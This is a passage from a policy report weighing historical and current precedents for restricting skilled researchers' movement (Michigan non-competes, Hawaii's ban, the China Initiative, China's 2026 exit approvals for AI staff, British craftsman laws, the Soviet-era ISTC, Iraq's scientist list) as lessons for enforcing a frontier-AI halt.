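In *Regional disadvantage*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the same accident to study emigration. They counted how often patents from 1975 to 1996 showed that an inventor had changed employers and moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes. To make the comparison fairer, they matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in the ten other states, which left 23,351 patents.

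The share of patents that revealed a move out of state rose from 0.24% to 0.32% in Michigan and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states. Emigration from Michigan roughly doubled relative to the comparison states, but more than half of that relative increase came from the fall in the comparison states.

Where the inventors moved is better evidence that non-competes caused the departures. In a version of the analysis that included moves to every state, the odds that a Michigan inventor would move to a non-enforcing state roughly doubled relative to the comparison group, while the odds of a move to an enforcing state fell by more than a quarter. If Michigan's economy alone had been driving people away, both odds should have risen. The authors also found no similar pattern in Ohio, a neighbouring state with similar economic troubles, and no increase in transfers within the same company,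 which a non-compete would not affect.

A non-compete can lead a worker to move to another state even without a lawsuit. An engineer described one such case in a chance conversation. He was working for an internet search company in New York when a competitor with an office nearby made him an offer. His employer threatened to sue, so the competitor moved the job to its California office. He said the non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today."

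The size of the effect is very uncertain because few people moved. The reported averages imply only about 50 moves in the whole matched sample, perhaps 20 of them from Michigan. In the main regression, which adjusts for differences between inventors, the estimated relative increase in the odds is about 4.6 times, with a margin of error from 1.8 to nearly 12.

### Did the best inventors leave first?

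Marx and colleagues conclude that the effect was strongest among inventors whose patents others cited more often and those who had worked with more people. If the same were true of AI researchers, a restriction would tend to drive out the people it was most meant to keep. The table gives the share of patents that showed a move to a non-enforcing state, with inventors split at the median on each measure.

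| Inventors | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Comparison states, before | Comparison states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cited | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Less cited | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| More collaborators | 0.21% | 0.51% | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| Fewer collaborators | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.17% | 0.11% |

The result for citations is weak. Within Michigan, emigration rose more among the less cited inventors. The more cited group stands out only because emigration by similar inventors elsewhere fell by more than half. The authors noticed this and repeated the analysis without California and Connecticut, where much of that fall occurred. The simple rates then supported their conclusion, but the regression gave a larger but very imprecise estimate for the less cited inventors.

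The evidence on collaborators is more convincing, since emigration by well-connected inventors more than doubled in Michigan itself while it fell slightly among other inventors there. It also makes sense, because people with many former colleagues hear about more jobs and are known to more employers. Frontier AI researchers usually work in large teams and change companies often, so most are probably well connected by this standard. Even so, each group contains only a handful of moves, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

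### Leaving the field instead

*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses*, a 2016 study in the *Journal of Regional Science*, found that after the rules changed, technical staff in Michigan became more likely to switch industries than similar workers in other states. Those who switched earned less afterwards, which suggests they could no longer use some of their skills.

An economist would normally count this as a waste, but it is close to what a halt agreement would be meant to achieve. A government would welcome a pre-training engineer moving to software for medical scans, even at a lower salary.

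In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023, revised January 2026), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei studied changes in the law in several states. Where non-competes became easier to enforce, companies invested more in research but produced fewer patents, and inventors changed jobs less. They see the drop in patents as a real loss of innovation. If the same happened in AI, restrictions on researchers might slow progress even if no particular kind of research were banned.

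### Hawaii lifts a restriction

Hawaii banned non-competes in new contracts for employees of technology businesses from 1 July 2015. The law defined these businesses as companies that earn most of their income from software or related services. Legislators argued that non-competes were driving skilled workers out of the state.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in other Hawaii industries and with technology workers in other states. They combined the two comparisons to remove the effects of anything that affected all of Hawaii or the whole technology industry. Their data came from the unemployment insurance records that employers file, so their study, unlike the Michigan studies, did not depend on patents.

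Before the ban, about 9.1% of jobs in Hawaii's technology companies ended each quarter. The combined comparison suggests that the ban raised this rate by about one percentage point, or 11%. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires and by 0.7% for all technology staff. The smaller rise for all staff is unsurprising, since the ban did not affect existing contracts and companies seldom renegotiate pay mid-year.

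The effects faded quickly. The increase in job endings fell from about 12% in the first year to 7% in the following six months, and the increase in new hires' pay fell from about 5.5% to 1.7%. The decline in departures is slightly odd, because the ban covered only new contracts, so its effect should have grown as more workers signed them. Some workers may have left early on because they didn't realise that their old clauses still applied.

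Other weaknesses make the Hawaiian result hard to generalise. It concerns a single, isolated state, and the same law banned clauses that stop former employees from approaching clients. The result also depends on the comparison. Comparing technology workers only with other workers in Hawaii gives an increase in job endings of 3% to 14%, depending on which industries are included. The records count everyone who leaves an employer, including people who retire or move to the mainland, so they cannot show whether the ban kept skilled workers in Hawaii.

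The same paper also followed individual careers, using a larger set of records from 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement had held 8% fewer jobs, and earned 4.6% less in total, than similar workers in a state that did not enforce non-competes. Those who started in stricter states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry. States differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence of cause than a sudden change in the law does, but the results are consistent with what happened in Michigan.

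### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme to stop economic espionage by the Chinese government. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin. Several cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

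The programme subjected people to official suspicion because of their background and foreign contacts, but it did not forbid anyone to change jobs or leave the country. It therefore resembles a researcher register more closely than a non-compete does.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traced researchers' moves through the institutions named on more than 200 million scientific papers, and counted the scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and later left. According to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures rose by 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Most scientists born in China still intended to stay.

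The 75% increase was measured without a comparison group, so it is unclear how many scientists would have left anyway. Xie and colleagues describe the rise in returns to China as steady, so some of it may continue an older trend. The pandemic, tighter visa rules and generous offers from Chinese universities could also explain part of it. Counts based on papers also miss scientists who left for companies that publish little.

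The same researchers also surveyed scientists of Chinese descent and received 1,304 replies. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), and 61% had considered leaving the country, according to Stanford SCCEI. Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to reply. Two of the researchers, Xie and Lin, also chair the data committee of an advocacy group, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). The figures may still be right, but a survey by people with no stake in the issue would be more persuasive.

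It also found that 45% of respondents were avoiding applications for federal grants, which may matter more for a register. They stayed in the country but avoided dealing with the government, because applying meant answering official questions and a mistake on a form could be used as evidence against them. AI researchers might likewise avoid any project that required them to declare themselves.

Scientists also changed what they worked on. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines a separate set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. After the investigations, scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions,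 and two had lost their funding for several years. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the interviews suggest that many scientists changed their behaviour without being investigated themselves.

### What a halt could expect

Non-competes have fairly modest effects on job changes. Even in Michigan, most inventors who would have changed jobs without the clauses still did. An employment restriction would therefore be unlikely to prevent job changes by every member of a small group, such as the roughly 150 people whom Luan would trust to train a frontier model.

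A rough calculation suggests that Michigan's non-competes prevented five to seven job changes within the state for every extra departure they caused. About 5.4% of the Michigan patents in the first study showed a job change within the state, so a fall of 15% to 20% is about one percentage point. In the second study, emigration to non-enforcing states was about 0.16 points higher than it would have been if Michigan had followed the comparison states. The two studies used different samples, so the true ratio could be quite different.

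Many employers would accept that ratio, but it looks much worse for a halt. The prevented moves were between companies in the same state. Under a halt, the equivalent moves would be between lawful employers in participating countries, and a register could record them. The extra departures were to places where the rule did not apply, and those moves would be the most important to prevent under a halt.

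If 1% of 5,000 frontier researchers moved to non-participating states each year without any restriction, 50 would leave. The 1% baseline is invented, since nobody has measured the real rate. If a restriction doubled the rate, as in Michigan's raw figures, 100 would leave each year. If it raised the rate by 75%, as after the China Initiative, about 88 would leave. The additional 38 to 50 people a year would be at most 1% of these researchers, but enough to staff several teams of the size Luan prefers.

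Michigan's inventors became less likely to move to states that enforced non-competes, so they were apparently choosing places where the restriction did not apply. Each country that joined a halt would leave AI researchers with one fewer such place to go, so persuading another rich country to join might prevent more departures than a longer employment ban at home.

### Why these cases may mislead

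The restrictions in Michigan and Hawaii were in employment contracts, so nobody risked prison for taking a job. The China Initiative brought criminal charges over scientists' links with China, not for moving there. A law criminalizing frontier research abroad would probably deter more people than a contract does. It might also stop those who left from ever coming back, since they could be arrested.

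Leaving was also much easier in these cases than it would be under a halt that most rich countries had joined. A Michigan inventor could move to California without getting a visa or learning a new language, and find some of the best technical jobs in the world. Scientists who returned to China often had family there and universities eager to hire them. Far fewer AI researchers would have a comparable reason to move to countries that hadn't joined the halt.

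An inventor could also do most of her work anywhere with a decent laboratory, but an AI researcher training a frontier model would need thousands of advanced chips, which she could not take with her. If chip controls worked, a non-participating state might recruit a whole team and still lack the chips to train such a model. This is probably the most important difference from the earlier cases, though it would matter less for new methods, since many of them need only a few chips.

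However, the increases measured in Michigan could underestimate the effect of a halt. A non-compete lets an employee stay in her current job, whereas a halt would abolish that job and every similar one in the participating countries. A researcher who wanted to continue her work would therefore have a stronger reason to leave than any inventor in Michigan had.

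## China's exit approvals for AI staff

China is the only country known to control the foreign travel of individual AI researchers at private companies. Since early 2026, some have needed official permission to go abroad. The government has not announced this policy, and most of the public information about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's reports without adding their own sources.

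### From advice to approval

China's limits on foreign travel by AI staff began as official advice. At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, a reprint from the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, says the advice also covered American allies. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that a foreign government would detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists staff poaching as another worry.

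Officials went further in the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus began in China and moved its registration to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026, while reviewing the sale, Chinese officials barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times. In April they ordered the companies to undo the deal. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes the travel ban as temporary and reports that Manus later promised to build products for the Chinese market. The ban was part of an investigation into one deal and not yet a general system of exit approval, but it showed other founders that registering a company abroad would not protect them while they were in China.

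In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies, and some of their employers hold their passports. Extending such restrictions to private companies was unusual. Bloomberg's sources did not think the change was necessarily a response to the Manus deal. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not comment.

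One other source, an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company, supports part of this account. He told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that staff with access to secrets, including him, had faced travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He is also unnamed, and he works on chips rather than models. If he is right, some staff at private companies already faced these controls before 2026, and the government may have extended an older secrecy rule to people whose employers do no classified work.

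### What the September rules allow

The best-documented measure is an exit and entry regulation that the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 31 July 2026 and that took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text with an English translation. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

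Article 4 also covers people who obtain travel documents by fraud and people who endanger national security while abroad. Bans for both groups last six months to three years, but the article sets no time limit for technology violations. Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this information if disclosing it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might first learn of her ban at the airport.

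Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think the new power is fairly narrow. They conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that officials can use it only against someone who has broken a rule, not merely because of her occupation or employer. They also find that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, reads Article 4 more broadly. It argues in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that the article gives officials a clear legal basis for bans on national security grounds even without a specific violation.

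The text of Article 4 fits the lawyers' reading better, but officials could also use a separate law. Since 2013, that law has let departments of the State Council stop any citizen from leaving the country if the departure may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation.

The September regulation does not explain the approvals that Bloomberg described, because they began months earlier and apply to people who have done nothing wrong. The approvals might rest on the 2013 law or on internal rules that companies enforce at the government's request. Song and Guan draw this distinction for public officials. An official who travels without her employer's approval has broken an internal rule, but border officers will stop her only if an authority has formally banned her from leaving. Nobody has reported which arrangement applies to AI staff. If the rules are internal, an engineer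 who still has her passport could probably board a plane, though she might be reluctant to return.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China also required exit approval, even for short trips, for the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work officials considered critical to national security. Two of Bloomberg's sources knew of several people whom agencies had told about the rule, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). It is unclear whether the rule covers the relatives of everyone on the list. The chip executive told Sing Tao that his wife and children could still travel and his children could apply to study abroad.

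Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the US-based Council on Foreign Relations, was shocked by the news and thought it was the first time China had extended such limits to relatives. However, HK01 reports that families of nuclear scientists and other restricted groups had already faced similar limits, so the new part may be applying them to private AI companies.

Bloomberg did not report an official reason for including families. The obvious reason is that a researcher whose children are in Beijing is much more likely to return from a conference in Singapore. Microsoft's experience in China suggests how much family matters. In 2024 the company offered 1,000 of its top engineers there a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Two people told Reuters that many senior engineers instead left Microsoft for Chinese universities and companies,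 where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. Most of the engineers turned down the offer without any government stopping them, so the family rule would mainly affect the minority who wanted to go. It would also restrict relatives who may know nothing about AI.

No further travel measure seems to have become public by November 2026.

### How the list seems to work

Bloomberg's sources describe something close to a register of researchers, combined with a travel restriction. The table lists what they told Bloomberg and what remains unknown.

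| | What the sources describe | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "Relevant authorities" | Which agency, and whether a single agency handles every case |
| Who goes on the list | People whom officials consider critical to the country | Any written criteria |
| How people find out | Government agencies tell them | Whether officials list anyone without telling them |
| What people must do | Get approval before foreign travel | How long approval takes and how often officials refuse it |
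| How the list changes | Officials plan to add more people over time | How many people are on it, and how anyone comes off it |

The refusal rate matters most for judging how strict the system is, but existing reports don't show whether officials approve or refuse most requests. If they approve 95% within a week, the list is mainly a way to learn who is travelling, whereas refusing most requests would make it close to a travel ban.

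The size of the list is also uncertain. The technical reports for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 together credit 544 people, so a few hundred names could cover most of the leading model builders at the companies that published them. A list that also included chip designers, founders and families would be much longer.

Officials choose people by their importance rather than their rank or employer, which makes the list harder to evade than one based on job titles or exams. But officials have to know who is important, and they would presumably need help from the companies or other researchers to find out. A rule without published criteria is also harder to appeal than Taiwan's travel approvals, which depend on something a person can check.

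### Does the draft export catalogue cover know-how?

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. It was still a draft on 17 November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. However, companies have had to register exports of all 40 since the day of the announcement.

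The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that compute. The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because it includes several kinds of ranking and does not specify an official one.

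The controlled technology includes a model's weights and source code, as well as its architecture and the methods for training it efficiently, much of which an engineer can remember. Three specific events trigger registration: selling a technology abroad, licensing it abroad, and a foreign takeover of its owner, as in the Manus case. Staff changing jobs is not on the list, though the commerce ministry can add other events later. Published research and open-source technology would be exempt, and the ministry plans automatic licences for some international research projects.

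The draft therefore covers know-how but does not explicitly control the people who have it. Other rules may fill part of this gap. In August Song and Guan advised Chinese companies to consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review the case of any employee who planned to join a foreign competitor. If the draft became law and officials treated conversations as transfers, an engineer who explained a restricted training method to a foreign company without a licence might be committing a violation. The commerce ministry could then use Article 4 to stop her from leaving China.

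An exit ban with no fixed end would work best against someone who passed on secrets by video call, or during a short trip abroad before returning to China. It would come too late for someone who emigrated before sharing secrets, although the threat of not being allowed to leave again might keep her from ever visiting her parents.

### Effects so far

Bloomberg predicted that the travel rules would make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers might have to choose early in their careers between staying and going abroad. This is plausible, because an engineer who expects to become important enough for the list has a reason to leave before being added to it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing researchers home, but that these might now be "one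 way journeys". These comments are not evidence that anyone has changed plans.

The observed changes mostly concern companies. Chinese founders still move to Singapore but are more discreet about it, according to Hindustan Times. Some start their companies there from the beginning and give up Chinese state grants. Others form founding teams in which only some members are Chinese citizens. A few prominent companies have instead moved their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to get permission to list their shares there.

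Founders still find ways to leave China for Singapore despite much tighter controls. The effect of the travel rules cannot be judged from these moves, because Singapore's main attraction is access to American investors and China has also restricted foreign investment in its AI companies.

The draft catalogue has also affected Chinese AI companies before becoming law. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without sharing the weights. If more Chinese companies stop sharing weights, foreign rivals will have more reason to recruit their engineers, which could increase pressure on the travel rules.

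The best figures on researchers predate the approvals. In 2025 China lost a net 1,729 top AI researchers while the United States gained 2,145, according to a Carnegie Endowment study summarised by HK01. But the share of AI researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who worked in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. China's growing AI industry and stricter American visa rules may explain the rise, according to the study. Because the share was already rising, a further increase in 2026 would not prove that exit approvals had worked.

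The effect of exit approvals on people who might return to China will be especially hard to measure. A Chinese researcher in California who turns down a job in Beijing because she might not be able to leave again will not appear in any count of departures. The reported approvals concern Chinese citizens, but they may also make some young foreign technologists hesitate to come, even as China tries to attract them with a visa it introduced in October 2025.

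### A list designed for national advantage

China restricts these researchers so that they keep building better AI at home. A listed engineer at DeepSeek loses some freedom to travel but keeps her job, her salary and her access to chips. A halt agreement would also take away her work. Even if nearly everyone on China's list stays, that would be weak evidence that they would stay under a halt.

If five of China's hundred best AI engineers emigrated, its companies would be only slightly weaker, because the other 95 would remain. Under a halt, the five who left would be the main concern.

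The list's secrecy would also be a problem. To trust a halt, the United States would need some assurance that China's best researchers had stopped frontier work, and a list that only the Chinese government can read provides none. The government could even use it to gather those researchers quickly for a covert project.

If China did join a halt, it could use its existing exit approvals to restrict AI staff from travelling to non-participating states, whereas the United States would first need a new law.

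China's current rules would also conflict with the safe travel that MIRI's draft treaty promises whistleblowers. A Chinese engineer who wanted to go abroad to report a secret state project might first need permission from the government running it. Even if officials let her go, they could keep her husband and children in China.

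## Past attempts to hold skilled people in place

China's exit approvals for AI staff are too new to show whether such controls work, but other governments were trying to keep skilled people in place long before. For more than a century, Britain threatened to penalize craftsmen who went abroad and the people who recruited them. After the Cold War, Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research at home. In 2002 UN inspectors asked Iraq for a list of its weapons staff so that they could find and question them.

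### Britain's craftsmen

Around 1718 John Law, a Scottish banker with great influence over the French government, began bringing British watchmakers and metalworkers to France. Parliament responded in 1719 with a law aimed mainly at recruiters. Anyone who enticed a craftsman to work abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. By 1750 Parliament had raised this to £500 and a year in prison for each craftsman, or £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence.

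The law treated the craftsmen themselves less harshly at first. A British ambassador or consul could warn a man working abroad to come home. If he did not return within six months, he lost any land and goods he had in Britain, could no longer inherit anything there, and legally became an alien. These penalties were severe mainly for men with property. If a witness swore that a craftsman was preparing to leave the country, a magistrate could jail the craftsman unless he gave a financial guarantee.

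The warnings worked for a while, and diplomats persuaded some craftsmen to come back from France. But some of those who had organised the recruiting soon went back there and resumed it. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of British and French rivalry in the eighteenth century, finds that France went on recruiting key British workers despite the law.

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) describes how French recruiters later operated, based on evidence given to Parliament in 1824. They visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. Once the workers were in France, their new employers held them there with contracts, debts and a passport system run jointly with the police. Some employers nevertheless sent workers back to England to get the latest machines and recruit more people.

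Enforcement at British ports depended largely on an oath that emigrants swore to customs officers, and emigrants could lie. When Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools in the 1810s, American customs officers asked whether he had sworn falsely to leave Britain. He jokingly quoted an old poem, saying that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it. The officers laughed and wrote down his answer. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found few documented cases like this, though people who lie under oath seldom leave a record of it. He relied mainly on the papers of the Board of Trade, which did much to coordinate the policy. He concluded that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

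### What Samuel Slater took with him

The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in a water-powered mill in Derbyshire. He left for the United States in 1789, aged 21, disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. A newspaper report had encouraged him to go. Pennsylvania had paid John Hague £100 and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. Skilled workers therefore had to weigh Britain's penalties against American rewards.

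Customs officers searched passengers bound for America, so Slater carried no drawings or models. American Heritage's *Father of Our Factory System* reports that his apprenticeship papers were the only ones he took. He carried the knowledge his future employers needed in his memory, which the officers could not search.

Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned a spinning frame, but it worked poorly. According to City Journal, the two Scotsmen who supervised its construction had only observed the English system and had never run a mill. Slater wrote to Brown that December to offer his services, and within days he received a reply saying the firm needed someone who knew this kind of spinning. He built working machines with the firm's money and help from skilled local craftsmen, and by 1793 they had opened the first successful cotton mill in the United States. Lehigh University's *Samuel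 Slater* credits Slater, the firm's money and the craftsmen for this success.

A machine was much less useful if it arrived without an expert. In 1783 somebody shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia. Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a less advanced machine, tried to assemble the mule and failed. Jeremy uses this case to argue that a new technology needs an informed mechanic when it first reaches a country. Once local people have mastered it, they can learn improvements from drawings, books or sample machines.

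By the 1820s this second stage had begun, though British experts disagreed about how far it had gone. A group of London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere replied that even a scale model would not be enough and the French would need a full-sized machine. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated his foreign rivals, who did not yet have the precision tools Maudslay had developed. If AI follows the same pattern, restrictions on people would slow the spread of a method most when it is new and few people have used it.

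It is hard to say how much the British laws delayed anyone. *Father of Our Factory System* claims that British agents and the navy intercepted almost all the machinery that Americans tried to smuggle out in Slater's time. But by 1824 ministers knew that even very bulky machines were leaving the country. A catalogue summary of a later book by Jeremy lists the laws as one of several barriers, along with secretive factory owners, a shortage of technical books and differences in local methods. Nobody counted the craftsmen who stayed in Britain only because they feared the penalties.

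### Parliament's inquiry of 1824

In February 1824 Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons to examine the laws, including the ban on craftsmen emigrating. Hansard's *Artizans, Machinery, Combination Laws*, part of the official record of debates, reports his argument that even a £500 fine had failed to stop emigration. He also called the ban unfair, because a gentleman could spend his fortune in France, while a craftsman whose only wealth was his skill could not use it there.

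William Huskisson, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, supported the inquiry. He thought the ban had produced only perjury, since anyone willing to "swallow the customhouse oath" could leave. He also knew of British workers in France who would have come home when business was bad there, but thought the law barred them from returning.

The committee reported in May. In resolutions printed in Hansard, it said that many able craftsmen had gone abroad despite the laws, and that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, for any law to stop those determined to leave. Some had stayed away because they wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving. The committee called the laws "unjust and impolitic" and recommended repealing them entirely, which Parliament did that year.

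The committee was probably right that evasion of the ban was widespread, since Jeremy reached a similar view of enforcement 150 years later, working mostly from the government's own files. But the inquiry was not neutral. Hume had announced his conclusion before the committee heard any witnesses, and Huskisson admitted he had little doubt about his own. In 1825 another member of the committee complained, according to Hansard, that it had passed a string of resolutions without explaining the grounds for them.

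Parliament kept its controls on exporting machinery until 1843, which gave foreigners a new reason to recruit British workers. In 1826 Hume presented petitions from Manchester's machine-makers and their workmen, who reported that foreigners had come to the city to hire craftsmen and had promised to stop if they could buy the machines instead (Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*). The petitioners wanted to export more and may have exaggerated. Still, a country that cannot buy enough AI chips might likewise try harder to hire people who know how to manage with fewer.

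### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons saw their salaries shrink. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A separate centre opened in Ukraine.

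The ISTC helped weapons scientists develop proposals for civilian research, found governments to fund them, and monitored the work. Most of the scientists stayed at their old institutes. The centre had no power to stop scientists from leaving, so it relied on giving them a reason to stay.

The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* reports that the United States and other donors gave a total of $1 billion, which reached tens of thousands of experts. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that the centre spent $234 million on 702 life sciences projects involving about 10,000 specialists. That is about $23,400 per specialist over the life of the programme, including some money spent on equipment.

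The programme was cheap because Russian salaries had collapsed. AI researchers would cost far more. Paying 5,000 of them $350,000 each, roughly what junior researchers earn in a year at leading American laboratories, would cost $1.75 billion a year. Scher and colleagues nevertheless cite the centre in their draft treaty as a precedent for monitoring where experts work and for offering them incentives as well as penalties. Others have since proposed paid placements for AI researchers.

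### Would they have gone?

The best evidence on whether the money mattered comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. Their paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, uses answers from 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about 20% of whom said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. If the sample was representative, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

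Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider such a job, but Russian grants made no such difference. This suggests that Western grants offered something beyond extra research money, such as higher pay or foreign colleagues a scientist would not want to lose.

However, Western funders did not assign their grants at random. They may have picked scientists who already had foreign contacts and better prospects, and who would have turned down North Korea anyway. The comparison with Russian grants reduces this problem a little, because Russian funders also favoured capable people, but they may have favoured different ones.

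Considering a job is also different from taking it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Schweitzer had been the centre's first executive director, so he knew the field well but was not disinterested. Secret sales are also hard to count. If he was roughly right, most people who left weapons work stayed in Russia, many of them without a Western grant.

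Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, argued that the International Science and Technology Center had kept thousands of weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union doing peaceful research. An early review, the National Academies' *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center*, judged its first two years a success. The centre employed thousands of people, but it is difficult to credit it with keeping them at home because nobody knows how many would otherwise have emigrated. Those who considered working for a hostile state may also have stayed because of family ties, fear of prosecution or the lack of an offer.

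### What critics found

In 2001 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the US State Department lacked complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were and where they worked, although it was trying to reach them. The department also could not reach senior scientists at some important defence institutes (GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*), so the people with the most dangerous knowledge could have been the hardest to help. An earlier GAO audit found that some of the money had gone on Russian taxes.

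Paying for civilian research also did not necessarily end weapons research. Most recipients still worked at institutes that developed weapons, and the centre's projects took up only part of their time, so the National Academies acknowledged that they might be spending some of their remaining time on weapons. A programme for AI researchers would face the same difficulty if it paid someone to work on safety three days a week and nobody knew what she did on the other two.

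Money can also attract new people to a field. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a separate programme with similar aims, run by the US Department of Energy. Digges (2008) reported that many of the scientists the programme helped were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, and that institutes in Russia and Ukraine had used the money to train new staff. Governments can still pay people, but this is a reason to finalise the list of eligible people before announcing the money.

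Keeping scientists at home did not stop their knowledge from spreading abroad either. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that by the late 1990s the danger came increasingly from foreign specialists who trained at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Counting emigrants would not have revealed this problem, because the teachers had stayed in Russia.

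Russia eventually withdrew from the ISTC, and in the early 2010s officials were negotiating to close the Moscow headquarters. The Russian government had always been able to end the arrangement, however much the scientists liked the grants.

### Iraq's list

The UN Security Council demanded the names of Iraq's past and present weapons staff in November 2002. On 12 December Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, wrote to Iraq asking for the list. He suggested building it like a pyramid, from the leaders down through managers, scientists and engineers to technicians, but leaving out the most basic workers. According to the United Nations' *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, he wanted to choose people to interview and find out where the former staff of the biological weapons programme were then working.

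Iraq gave the UN the names of more than 500 scientists involved in producing weapons on 28 December, according to UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002). The list arrived on time and at first looked like cooperation.

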